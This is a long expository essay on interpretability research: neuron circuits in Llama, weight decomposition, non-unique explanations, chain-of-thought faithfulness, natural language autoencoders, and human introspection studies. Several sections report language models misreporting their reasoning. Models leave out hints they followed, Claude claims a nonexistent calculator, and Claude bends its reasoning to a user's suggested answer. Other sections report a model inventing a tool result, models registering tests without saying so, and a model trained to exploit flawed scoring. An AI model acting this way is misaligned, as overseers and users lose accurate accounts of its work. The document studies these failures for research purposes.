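Here $m(M)$ is the result for the full model and $m(\varnothing)$ is the result with every unit held at its average. If the full model favours "are" by 4.0, the circuit by 3.8 and the empty circuit by 0, the score is 0.95. A second score, *completeness*, applies the same formula to everything except the circuit, so a perfect circuit scores 1 on faithfulness and 0 on completeness. The name "faithfulness" is a little misleading, because the formula compares only the outputs of the circuit and the full model, not how they reach them.

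Neurons had done much worse on this test than the features of sparse autoencoders. Earlier comparisons had used the output of the feed-forward layer, after the layer has mixed its neurons into an update to the vector. Arora and colleagues made two changes, one of which was to use the neurons' activations before the mixing. This made the circuits about 100 times smaller. They suspect that single neurons are more natural units because the layer's nonlinear function acts on each of them separately.

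They also replaced integrated gradients with a scoring method called RelP, which treats each nonlinear step as if it were linear for the given prompt. RelP needs one backward pass, compared with ten for integrated gradients in their set-up. With RelP, about 200 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B got nearly perfect scores on both measures. This closed the gap with autoencoder features without requiring a second network to be trained.

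This partly answers Ameisen and colleagues, whose comparison favoured transcoder features. Arora and colleagues point out that the comparison covered only neurons whose weak activations were set to zero, not neurons traced with a gradient method. But the new measurements compare neurons with autoencoder features, not transcoder features, and they come from one grammatical task with templated sentences.

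Arora and colleagues also repeated the Dallas experiment on a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained for chat. Their method selected 257 neurons, from which they picked 23 by hand. These fell into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital", that match the groups in the earlier study of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. Across 50 questions of this kind, adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron switched most answers from the capital to the state.

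Another method found the same intermediate steps in another company's model, which is encouraging, but the researchers knew which groups to look for when they chose the 23 neurons. Some labels are also loose. One neuron in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group is described as "words ending in 'un'". The other 234 neurons do not appear in the diagram. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. On the verb task, it took about 100,000 connections among 1,000 neurons to get a faithfulness score above 0.8.

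### Groups that recur across prompts

Arora and colleagues chose a task and looked for the neurons behind it. Shilov and colleagues first looked for neurons that matter together, then tried to work out what they do. For each of ten million prompts, they used their gradient score to list the five most important neurons in each layer. They then built a network linking pairs of neurons that appear together in these lists unusually often. Most of Shilov and colleagues work at Goodfire, the company that published Cammarata's essay.

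Whether two neurons appear together unusually often depends on how common each one is. Suppose two neurons each make the lists on 1 per cent of ten million prompts. By chance, they would appear together on about 1,000 prompts, with a standard deviation of about 32. If they appear together on 3,000, that is about 63 standard deviations above chance, which suggests a real connection. Two neurons that each make the lists on 10 per cent of prompts would appear together on 100,000 prompts by chance. Shilov and colleagues kept links at least 8 standard deviations above chance. They then used a standard algorithm to divide the resulting network into *communities*, groups with many strong links inside and few to the outside. They ran it at six settings, from coarse to fine, and kept communities of up to 128 neurons.

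Neurons that appear together may still not cause anything together, so the researchers tested the communities on another ten million prompts. They compared the model's next-token probabilities before an ablation, $p$, with those after it, $q$, using a measure called the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_i p_i\ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The divergence is 0 if the probabilities don't change. If a model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, a shift to 0.8 and 0.2 gives a divergence of about 0.04, and a swap to 0.1 and 0.9 gives about 1.76.

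For a community $C$ and a set of layers $S$, the three tests are

$$D(p\,\|\,p_{\text{without }C\text{ in }S})\ge 0.7$$

$$D(p\,\|\,p_{\text{only }C\text{ in }S})\le 0.2$$

$$D(p\,\|\,p_{\text{without }S})\ge 0.7$$

The community has to be *necessary*, so removing it must change the prediction. It also has to be *sufficient*, so removing the other feed-forward neurons in those layers must leave the prediction unchanged. Finally, the layers have to matter to the prediction, because any group of neurons would be sufficient in layers that contribute nothing to it. In the second and third tests, the researchers keep any "always on" neurons in those layers running. There are 17 of these in total, and each is among the most important neurons on more than a fifth of prompts.

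### Six neurons and the word "an"

After "Diagnostic services play an", Llama-3.1-8B's most likely next word is "essential", with a probability of 0.75. When Shilov and colleagues removed six neurons, one in each of six layers, the most likely word became "crucial", which is ungrammatical after "an". They repeated this on 8,000 random prompts ending in "an" and got a median divergence of 4.99. Removing six random neurons changed most predictions very little.

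The researchers then did the reverse, removing all but ten of the 86,016 neurons in the six layers. They kept the same six neurons and four always-on neurons. The median divergence was only 0.053, so the predictions hardly changed.

Removing the six as well, which left only the always-on neurons, gave a median divergence of 3.15. Removing only the six therefore did more damage than removing nearly everything in their layers. This may be because other neurons in these layers make words like "crucial" more likely, and the six normally outweigh them.

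To find out how the six work together, Shilov and colleagues took 100 prompts on which the group had passed the tests, removed the other neurons in the six layers apart from the always-on ones, and tried all 64 combinations of the six:

| Which of the six neurons they kept | Mean divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| All except those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| All except those in layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
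| Only the one in layer 14 | 0.68 |
| Only those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| Only those in layers 5 and 12 | About 0.2 |
| None | 4.56 |

The neuron in layer 14 produces most of the effect by itself, but removing it alone changes almost nothing because the others compensate. Shilov and colleagues call this "redundant voting". Someone who ablated the six neurons one at a time would conclude that none of them mattered, as with the two-neuron network that fast-tracks a patient if either neuron is active. By contrast, in a community that copies a name from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the mean divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

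The "an" neurons are a good explanation of why the next word starts with a vowel sound, but they don't explain why the model produced "essential" rather than "important" or "integral".

### What counts as explained

Shilov and colleagues report that their communities explain 10.3 per cent of the held-out prompts. The figure falls to 8.7 per cent if one community has to account for at least four layers, and to 3.3 per cent if it has to account for at least twelve.

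"Explained" here means that some community passes all three tests in at least one layer. The attention steps and all the other layers run as usual, and they may contribute most of the answer. The tests also cover only the last token of the prompt, so for "2+5=" they would miss any neurons that process the 2 and the 5 at those digits' positions.

Some groups pass the tests by luck. As a control, the researchers shuffled neurons between communities within each layer, without changing the size of any community. The shuffled groups explained 2.9 per cent of prompts, compared with 9.9 per cent for the real groups in the same experiment. Passing the tests on a particular prompt therefore does not prove that the neurons form a meaningful unit.

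Shilov and colleagues had a language model sort the communities from one of the six settings by function. Of the prompts these communities explained, 31 per cent involved common phrases such as "each other", and 20 per cent involved suppressing particular words. Retrieving facts and computing answers accounted for 2.9 per cent, or less than 0.2 per cent of all prompts. Individual results in this category are impressive. For example, removing 42 neurons changed the completion of "799 = 17 x" from 47 to 43. But a physician's questions about a recommendation are mostly about facts and how the model combines them, and the method has so far explained very little of this. Shilov and colleagues caution that the method may have failed to find groups that exist.

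### Splitting the weights into simple parts

Neuron communities leave out attention, and they identify which neurons matter without describing the computation in the weights. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, take apart the weight matrices themselves. A weight matrix $W$ turns one vector into another, and they write it as a sum of *rank-one* parts:

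$$W\approx\sum_c u_c v_c^{\top}$$

Each part takes the dot product of its input with $v_c$ and outputs $u_c$ multiplied by the result. With $v=(3,4)$ and $u=(1,2)$, the input $(1,0)$ has a dot product of 3, so the output is $(3,6)$. The input $(4,-3)$ has a dot product of $12-12=0$, so the part contributes nothing.

Any matrix is a sum of such parts in endlessly many ways, so Bushnaq and colleagues train the parts to meet four requirements:

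- The parts add up to the model's original weights. A leftover part absorbs any difference, and training keeps it small.
- The model needs as few parts as possible on any one input.
- The output stays the same for every selection of parts that includes the needed ones.
- Each part is as simple as possible.

To apply the third requirement, they train a second network that gives every part an importance $g$ between 0 and 1 at each token. They then multiply each part by a factor between $g$ and 1 and check whether the output changes. A part with importance 1 has to stay whole, while a part with importance 0 can be kept, removed or shrunk by any amount without changing the output. There are too many combinations to try them all, so training tries random ones and also searches for those that change the output most. They call the method *adversarial* parameter decomposition because of this search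 for the worst case.

Removing all the supposedly unimportant parts at once and comparing the outputs is a much easier test, but it can miss parts that affect the output. Suppose one part adds 5 to the score for "her" and another subtracts 5. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so both would be classed as unimportant, although removing either one alone would change it. A decomposition could also pass the easier test even if it were unrelated to how the model works. Someone could invent a separate part for every training prompt, designed to produce the right output on that prompt when all the others are off. This is a lookup table, and it fails the stricter test because its parts interfere with one another when several are on.

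Bushnaq and colleagues tried the method on a small language model with four blocks and 67 million parameters. They divided its 24 weight matrices into 38,912 parts, of which about 10,000 were ever important and an average of 205 were important at each token. When they repeated the process with between half and four times as many parts available, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. The number of transcoder features in use, by contrast, grew roughly in step with the number available. This is evidence that the method avoids feature splitting.

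It can also explain some of what attention does, which attribution graphs of transcoder features leave out. In the second block, one part responds to "is" and other forms of "to be", and another responds to "it". Together they make the model attend from "is" back to "it". This mechanism is crude and often connects "is" to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

When only the parts that the method marks as important were running, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 8 to 12 per cent of its training, so those parts do not account for all of the original's performance.

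### How the model chose "her"

After "The princess lost", the small model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues used the adversarial test to look for the parts behind this prediction, and kept 150. They traced the two strongest routes to the output. One starts at "princess" and carries information about female gender to the position of "lost" through attention in the last block. When they removed the part at the end of this route from the full model, the top prediction changed to "his". The other route detects the verb "lost" and promotes pronouns that could follow it.

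They then repeated the search with the easy test and found a circuit of just six parts, which are almost exactly the main parts of those two routes. On its own, this circuit gives "her" a probability of 0.895.

The six-part account is easy to follow, but its high probability for "her" is a sign that something is missing. The full model gives "her" a much lower probability because it includes computations that favour other words, which the circuit leaves out. When the adversarial search could switch parts outside the circuit back on, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005. Under the same attack, the 150-part circuit still gave "her" a probability of 0.443. Bushnaq and colleagues think that many published circuits have the same fault, because the researchers who found them removed everything else at once.

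They also tested whether they understood a part well enough to change what it does. One part in the third block is active on the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)". They replaced its output direction $u$ with the direction for the letter "o", so that the model would turn emoticons into surprised faces. The edit worked, with some side effects on other text, and is good evidence that they understood what this part does. Training extra weights with LoRA on 947 examples was better at both producing the "o" and leaving other text alone. With only ten examples, LoRA had fewer side effects than the edit on nearby text but more elsewhere. The researchers say they chose this task because the model had a few parts that seemed to deal only with emoticons.

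### When several explanations pass the same test

The six-part and 150-part circuits give different accounts of one prediction. Statisticians call a model *identifiable* if the data can single out one set of values for its parameters. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether explanations of neural networks are identifiable in this sense, so that a good enough test would always leave only one explanation.

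Researchers trained a network with two inputs and two layers of three neurons to compute XOR. The network was small enough for them to try every possible circuit. They found 85 that gave the right answer on every test input with the rest of the network removed.

They then asked which logical operation each neuron in a circuit could be performing. Even a single neuron's operation can be ambiguous. Suppose its activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when only one is 1, and 1 when both are. The neuron computes OR if any activation above 0.25 counts as "on", but AND if the threshold is 0.75. The 85 circuits had an average of 536 consistent interpretations each.

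Méloux and colleagues also started with a procedure for computing XOR and looked for a place in the network that carried it out. For instance, a network could check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or check separately whether only the first is 1 and whether only the second is. To test a match, the researchers swapped internal states between runs and checked that the network and the procedure responded the same way. They tried only two procedures and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each.

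The counts may exaggerate the problem, since some of the 85 circuits presumably differ only by a connection that does nothing. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proposes separating trivial differences from serious ones by dividing the number of connections two circuits share by the number that appear in at least one of them. Two circuits with 100 connections each, 20 of them shared, have an overlap of 20/180, or 0.11. If both reproduce the model's behaviour and the overlap is small, they are substantially different explanations.

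When Méloux and colleagues widened the layers of their networks from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, up to about four tasks. A language model is far larger than these networks but also learns far more tasks, so it is hard to say which effect would be stronger. Méloux and colleagues accept that their networks are drastically different from language models, but think anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger networks has to show why.

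Some evidence suggests that it does not. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports tests of every subset of selected neuron groups in language models from three families. In one of its studies, setting neurons to zero and replacing their activations with those from another prompt led to opposite conclusions about the same neurons. Zero is an arbitrary baseline, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out, while the other method needs a suitable second prompt, according to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026). Shilov and colleagues used zeros in all three of their tests, so it is worth checking whether the "an" neurons pass with other replacements.

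Two circuits with different structures can also carry out the same computation. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) describes an experiment in which Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the task the same, varied the input statistics and found such circuits. In such cases, researchers can disagree about which units belong in the circuit and still agree about how the model works.

Méloux and colleagues discuss whether an explanation needs to be unique. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that refer to different underlying quantities but make identical predictions, and nobody has to choose between them. An explanation of a model might likewise be good enough if it lets people predict and control the output. This is a reasonable standard, but circuits whose predictions match on one prompt can differ on others. Bushnaq and colleagues used the easy test to find a six-part circuit for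 "The prince lost his crown". It correctly predicts "his", but it still predicts "his" when "prince" is changed to "princess", where the full model predicts "her".

Stricter tests can rule out some of these competing explanations. Méloux and colleagues don't think choosing the smallest circuit is enough, because they see little reason to dismiss a completely different explanation for having one more unit. They would rather require a justification for omitting the other units. The adversarial test does something close to this, and it rules out both the lookup table and the six-part circuit for the princess.

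It is not clear how strict the test should be. Bushnaq and colleagues' own decomposition holds up fairly well when the search for the worst combination takes 20 steps, with a divergence of 0.83, but the divergence rises to 25 at 160 steps. They do not think a decomposition should withstand every possible attack, because a long enough search can combine tiny effects from many unused parts into a large one that would never occur in practice. They suggest testing only ablations someone might realistically want to perform.

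A stricter test also makes the explanation longer. In the princess example, it raised the number of parts from six to 150, and Bushnaq and colleagues did not try to work out what most of them do.

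## What models say about their own reasoning

Tracing a circuit requires access to a model's weights and hours of a specialist's time. A physician using a chatbot usually has neither, but she can ask it why it recommended fast-tracking a patient and get a reply in plain English within seconds. That reply helps explain the recommendation only if it accurately describes how the model produced it.

Anthropic's researchers could check one such reply because they had already drawn an attribution graph of the computation the model was asked to explain. They had asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59, and it had answered "95". *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes two parallel paths inside the model. One estimated the sum at somewhere near 92. The other worked out only the last digit, which is 5 because 6 + 9 = 15. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. But when the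 researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the schoolbook method, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the 1, and then add the tens.

There is good evidence that the last-digit path is real. One of its features is also active when the model predicts the year in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, whose volume numbers count up from 1959. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding two numbers that both end in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

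Anthropic suggests that the mismatch arises because the model learned the two skills separately. It learned to describe addition by imitating people's written descriptions, which mention carrying the one. It had no such guide when learning to add, so it developed whatever method worked. Another model may use a different method. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* reports that Llama-3.1-8B adds by manipulating circular representations of numbers, in which counting up far enough leads back to the start, as on a clock face.

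The schoolbook account justifies the answer 95, since anyone who follows it gets 95. It also predicts the model's answer to every other sum the model gets right. It is false only as an explanation of how the model got its answer, so a user who sees only the answers would have no reason to doubt it.

### Reasoning written before the answer

The model's account of the sum came after the answer, so it could not have influenced it. A chain of thought comes first and becomes part of the model's input, so it can help produce the answer. Researchers call a chain of thought *faithful* to the degree that it matches the process that produced the answer.

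Anthropic's researchers compared the steps Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote with graphs of its internal computation. For the square root of 0.64, the written steps agreed with the graph, which contained features for the square root of 64. For the cosine of 23,423, the model wrote that it had used a calculator. It had no calculator, and the graph showed no sign of any calculation, although these graphs are incomplete and might have missed one.

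In the third case, the user asked for five times the same cosine and said they had worked it out by hand and got 4. The model divided 4 by 5 and presented the result, 0.8, as the cosine. When the researchers suggested other answers, the model changed its written reasoning to arrive at those instead. Suggesting an answer did not have this effect with the square root, which the model kept calculating correctly.

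### Planting a hint

A cheaper test needs only the model's text. *Lie to Me* (2026) sets out the usual procedure. Researchers put a multiple-choice question to a model and record its answer, $a_{\text{base}}$. They then ask again with a hint that points to one option, $a_{\text{target}}$, and record the new answer, $a_{\text{hint}}$. They count the hint as having influenced the model if

$$a_{\text{hint}}\neq a_{\text{base}}\quad\text{and}\quad a_{\text{hint}}=a_{\text{target}}$$

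Only where a hint changed the model's answer do researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint. If a hint changed 100 answers and the reasoning mentioned it for 20 of them, the other 80 chains of thought left out something that affected the answer.

Turpin and colleagues used tests of this kind in 2023 and found that when a biasing cue had produced a model's answer, the model justified the answer without mentioning the cue. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) tested newer models trained through reinforcement learning (trial and reward) to reason before answering. The share of cases in which these models mentioned the hints they relied on was often below one in five (reviewed in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, 2026). *Lie to Me* tested 12 models on 498 questions with six types of hint. In 10,276 of the 35,856 runs with a hint, or 29 per cent, the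 model switched to the hinted answer.

Some of those switches may have had nothing to do with the hint. A model that picks one of four options at random will switch to the hinted answer in ¾ × ¼, or 19 per cent, of trials. An explanation that leaves out the hint is then accurate. The test can also be too lenient, because a model may mention the hint, write that it will ignore it, and follow it anyway.

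Even so, the omissions matter in practice. Suppose a chatbot recommends fast-tracking a patient because the referral letter contains the words "probably cardiac", but its stated reasoning cites only the ECG. The physician will mistake the recommendation for a second, independent opinion.

### When the model has to write it down

Emmons and colleagues argued in 2025 that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. A model can use a hint such as "the answer is C" in a single pass, without writing anything about it. If using the hint takes more computation than the model can do without writing, the work has to appear in the text.

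An earlier experiment had covered only Google's Gemini models. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) repeated it on eleven models. A simple hint is hidden metadata in the prompt that gives the answer as a letter. A complex hint requires the model to calculate the letter, with A standing for 0, B for 1 and so on. For example, the hint might be "the remainder when 17 × 3 + 4 is divided by 4", which is 3, so the letter is D.

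The replication tested each model on 60 questions it had already answered correctly, so that it would not follow a hint just because it didn't know the answer. This restriction roughly halved how often Gemini 2.5 Flash followed complex hints, which suggests that guessing had inflated the earlier figure. The main finding of Emmons and colleagues held across the larger set of models.

Researchers can also test directly whether a model uses the reasoning it writes. Lanham and colleagues did this in 2023 by cutting the reasoning short or removing steps. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* inserts errors instead. If a wrong intermediate result leads to a correspondingly wrong answer, the model was using that step, but if the answer is still right, it may not have been. According to the paper's subtitle, task difficulty "shapes the causal role" of the text.

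When a model can solve a problem without writing out its reasoning, much of the reasoning it does write may come too late to affect the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites work by Boppana and colleagues in which models kept producing reasoning long after they had settled on an answer. Mirtaheri and Belkin trained *probes*, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, to predict whether the model would use a planted hint. According to *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), probes that read the activations before the model had written any reasoning predicted this as well as a second language model that read all of the reasoning.

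The argument from necessity is convincing for hard tasks, and it gives developers a good reason to monitor reasoning for signs of trouble. It helps the physician less, because weighing an ECG, a troponin result and an age is easy enough that a model can probably do it in one pass, without writing down the real grounds for its answer. As models improve, they will presumably be able to do more tasks this way.

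Text can also be necessary for a model to reach an answer without explaining that answer. Levy and colleagues, whom *Legibility is Not Interpretability* also cites, suggest treating a chain of thought as a store of the computation's current state instead of a message to a reader. Similarly, a person's rough notes for a long calculation can be essential to getting the answer but mean little to anyone else.

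### Checking a report against a known cause

Hint tests detect omissions, but they cannot confirm a positive claim such as "I gave the most weight to the ECG", because nobody knows how much weight an ordinary model actually gave each factor. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (Wang, 2026) proposes a standard for a related problem, in which language models explain people's choices. Under this standard, evidence supports an explanation only if it can distinguish that explanation from weaker rivals, such as a system that predicts the choice and then writes a plausible reason for it. A model's schoolbook account of how it added 36 and 59 fails this standard, because a model that had merely read about addition would give the same account.

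To meet the standard, researchers could choose how much each factor should count in a decision about chest pain, then train a model on thousands of cases decided by that rule without showing it the rule. They would then ask the model how much each factor counted.

The secret weights would have to conflict with medical textbooks. If the rule gave age over 65 twice the weight of a raised troponin, a model that repeated the textbooks would put the two in the wrong order. A second model, trained on the reverse weights, should give the reverse report. Even a correct report might come from the model working through imaginary cases and generalising from its own answers, which an outside observer could also do. The physician could still rely on the report, because it would correctly describe how the model decides.

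*Concept injection* tests a more direct kind of self-knowledge. Researchers add the direction for a chosen concept to a model's activations while it processes unrelated text, then ask whether it detects anything unusual. They know the right answer because they put the concept there. Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, found in 2025 that models can sometimes report what was injected (cited in Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*).

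Naming an injected concept is weak evidence by itself that a model is reporting its internal state, because the injection makes related words more likely whatever the question is. Amplifying the Golden Gate Bridge feature, for example, made Claude 3 Sonnet identify itself as the bridge, which was an effect of the change and not a report of it. For a report to be convincing, the model would have to state that something was unusual before writing any word related to the concept, since after that it could be drawing on its own text. It would also have to answer "no" when researchers had injected nothing.

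### Training a model to describe activations

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained a copy of a model to translate the model's activations into English, instead of asking the model about itself. In their *natural language autoencoder*, a *verbaliser* takes the activations from one layer at one token and writes a few short paragraphs about them. A *reconstructor* then tries to rebuild the activations from those paragraphs alone. The paragraphs replace the list of features that a sparse autoencoder would produce.

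The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE}=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}$$

Here $h$ is the original activation vector, $\hat h$ is the reconstructed one, and $\bar h$ is the average over many texts. Perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0.

Untrained copies of the model wrote nonsense, so the researchers first trained the verbaliser to imitate summaries of the preceding text that another Claude model had written. This gave scores of 0.3 to 0.4. They then rewarded the verbaliser for descriptions that led to accurate reconstructions, and scores rose to between 0.6 and 0.8. This reward does not require the descriptions to be true, or even readable. The initial training and a penalty for drifting away from it keep them in English.

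Some of the descriptions led to discoveries that the researchers could confirm by other means. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to solve a sum with a software tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had calculated 491 before calling the tool and had gone back to that result. An attribution graph supported this.

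The researchers also edited descriptions, rebuilt the activations from the original and edited versions, and added the difference to the model's state. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete a couplet with "rabbit", they changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse and changed the mentions of carrots and the rhyme to match. The model then ended the line with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. In another test, a system prompt promised a reward for even numbers while the user asked for an odd one, and the model nearly always gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd answers much more common.

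These edits are better evidence than the descriptions alone, because they connect the words to the model's behaviour. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) accept that the edited state helps cause the model's answers but question what the state is. It could be a belief about rewards, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs, and the same edit would change the answers in each case.

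### Does the model suspect a test?

Anthropic has used these descriptions to check whether models register that they are being tested, which they rarely write down. If they do register it, good behaviour in a safety test may be a poor guide to behaviour elsewhere. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs that Claude registered being tested in 16 per cent of cases in a test of whether it takes destructive actions while writing code, although Claude never mentioned it. The figure was 26 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and under 1 per cent in ordinary conversations.

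To get such figures, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read descriptions for 50 random tokens in each transcript and counted the transcript if any of them referred to a test. This method would count 22 per cent of transcripts even if only one description in 200 referred to a test by mistake. The low figure for ordinary conversations is evidence against errors at that rate everywhere, but errors could still be common on text that looks like an exam.

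The researchers also checked whether the measure changed when it should. It fell when they rewrote the tests to be more realistic, and it changed as expected when they steered the model towards or away from awareness of being tested. Šekrst and Geld reasonably object that a state representing only that a prompt looks artificial would change in the same ways. One way to distinguish the two explanations would be to give the model real requests in an exam format, such as a student's homework, and see whether the descriptions still refer to a test of the model.

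### Identifying an activation without describing it truthfully

The descriptions also contain mistakes. One description for the rabbit couplet quoted "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that false claims about the text were common and did not become rarer with training. Claims about a text's general theme were more reliable than claims about specific details, and claims that recurred at several tokens were more reliable than those that appeared once. A reader can check claims about the text against the text itself, but can't check claims about the model's reasoning this way.

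Šekrst and Geld argue that the method makes such errors likely, because a description can contain enough information to identify an activation without being true of it. For example, in Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' own results, the verbaliser was given a passage about Korean historical records and named a specific chronicle that the passage did not mention. The claim was false but pointed to the right subject. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that deleting a false but relevant claim generally harmed reconstruction more than deleting an irrelevant one. Deleting a true claim did even more harm, so training does favour truth to some extent.

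Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether descriptions that identify an activation also describe it accurately. The reconstructor stood in for a human reader and had an advantage over one, because it could compare each description with the real activation. It picked the right description over descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons, but picked it over a fluent alternative with one false claim only 60.2 per cent of the time.

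The result is only about one and a half standard errors above the 50 per cent that guessing would give, based on 35 comparisons and a standard error of 6.7 points. The experiment tested only one autoencoder, and it treated the verbaliser's description as the true one. If some of the claims that Denamganaï altered were already false, the reconstructor was sometimes choosing between two false descriptions, which would pull its score towards 50 per cent.

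### Tests with known answers

Researchers can avoid that problem by putting a known fact into the model themselves. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) used models trained to conceal a secret word. They used an autoencoder to describe the difference between each model's activations and those of the original model, and recovered the word for most of the models.

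A hidden motive is harder to find than a hidden word. Anthropic tested the method on the version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that it had trained to exploit flaws in scoring systems. An automated auditor that could read the descriptions, but not the training data that had implanted this motive, identified it in only 12 to 15 per cent of attempts. Without the descriptions, the auditor succeeded in under 3 per cent.

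Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, compared the descriptions of a model's activations with what the model reports when asked. They gave Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, blog posts, old books and essays by learners of English, and asked it for the blogger's age group, the book's period or the essay writer's native language. They tried 32 ways of phrasing the question. With almost every phrasing, the model answered more accurately from the descriptions than from the original text. Its activations therefore contained information that it did not reliably report. This does not show that the model used the information when processing the text, because the verbaliser that wrote the descriptions might have drawn the conclusion itself.

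They also tested for fabrication by having Qwen3-8B look something up with a broken tool. In the cases they kept, the model invented a result without disclosing that it had done so. Some descriptions of the invented passages contained phrases such as "mock license records". The results varied widely between training runs, so the researchers did not use this test to compare versions of the method.

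The descriptions improved on every score in the main comparison over the first 100 rounds of training, but some scores then stayed flat or fell while reconstruction kept improving. For example, the descriptions became less likely to mention how the model had solved a maths problem. Bazzani and Mossing suspect that training removes information that matters to an auditor but does little to help reconstruct the activations. A short final phase that rewarded true claims about the text and penalised false ones made the descriptions more accurate, but a longer one made them vague.

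Another of their tests comes closest to the physician's question. They gave 30 multiple-choice questions to Qwen3-8B with a black square beside each correct option, then one more with the square beside a wrong option. When the model got the last question wrong, they removed the misleading square and asked again to see whether the square had caused the error. A judge then had to work this out from a description of the model's activations at the square. Scores on this task rose early in training, but neither further training nor any change to the method improved them much.

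Bazzani and Mossing connect this with a result from Karvonen and colleagues (2026). Several methods of reading activations, including natural language autoencoders, were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether an edit to the prompt would change a model's behaviour. One possible reason is that activations contain little information about what the model would have done with a different prompt. If so, the physician would not learn from even a perfect translation of the activations whether a normal troponin would have changed the recommendation.

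## How well people can explain their own decisions

A patient can also ask a human physician whether she would have fast-tracked him if his troponin had been normal. She will probably answer at once, and he will probably believe her. She may remember how she reached the decision, or she may be inferring what a sensible physician would have thought, without noticing it. Psychologists have argued since the 1970s about whether people usually remember their reasons or infer them. *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* uses the evidence for inference to argue that people expect too much transparency from machines.

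### Four identical pairs of stockings

In the best-known experiment, interviewers pretending to run a consumer survey showed 52 passers-by a row of four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked which was the best quality. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) report in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one.

When the interviewers asked people why they had chosen a pair, nobody mentioned its position. When asked directly whether position might have mattered, nearly everyone said no. Nisbett and Wilson think people tried to explain their choices by looking for qualities that make stockings good, such as the knit, sheerness or weave. The pairs did not differ in any of these, so they can't explain the preference for pairs on the right. The researchers could only guess that shoppers looked from left to right and,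 out of habit, put off choosing until they had seen every pair.

In another experiment, 81 students memorised word pairs, some of which the researchers had designed to bring a particular word to mind later. For example, learning "ocean" with "moon" was supposed to make students think of Tide when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, the share of students who gave the target word rose from 10 to 20 per cent. Nearly all of them could still recall the word pairs, but they almost never gave the pairs as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

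People also said they were influenced by things that had no effect on them. Nisbett and Wilson had 152 students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some students read a version without a graphic description of the baby's messy crib. The description made no detectable difference to how moving students found the scene, but 86 per cent of those who read it said it had increased the impact.

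### Explanations that anyone could have given

According to Nisbett and Wilson, people explain their own behaviour by judging which causes would plausibly produce it, using theories shared across their culture, rather than by remembering how they reached a decision. If a man says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there, Nisbett and Wilson suspect that he asked himself why people in general enjoy parties, then quickly checked that the people he most dislikes had not been at this one.

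If they are right, an outsider who holds the same theories should be able to explain the man's behaviour as well as he can. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by having women read a file on an applicant for a job at a crisis centre. The researchers varied five factors, including whether the applicant was attractive, had superb academic credentials or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The readers rated her on intelligence, likeability, sympathy and flexibility, then said how much each factor had affected each rating. Different readers saw different versions, so the researchers could calculate the real average effect of each factor. They also asked observers who had not seen any file to guess the effects.

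For intelligence, the readers' reports had a correlation of 0.94 with the real effects, while the observers' guesses had a correlation of 0.98. For the other three ratings, the readers' correlations ranged from −0.31 to 0.14, and the observers did about as badly. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that an accurate explanation is evidence of inner access only if it is more accurate than an observer's.

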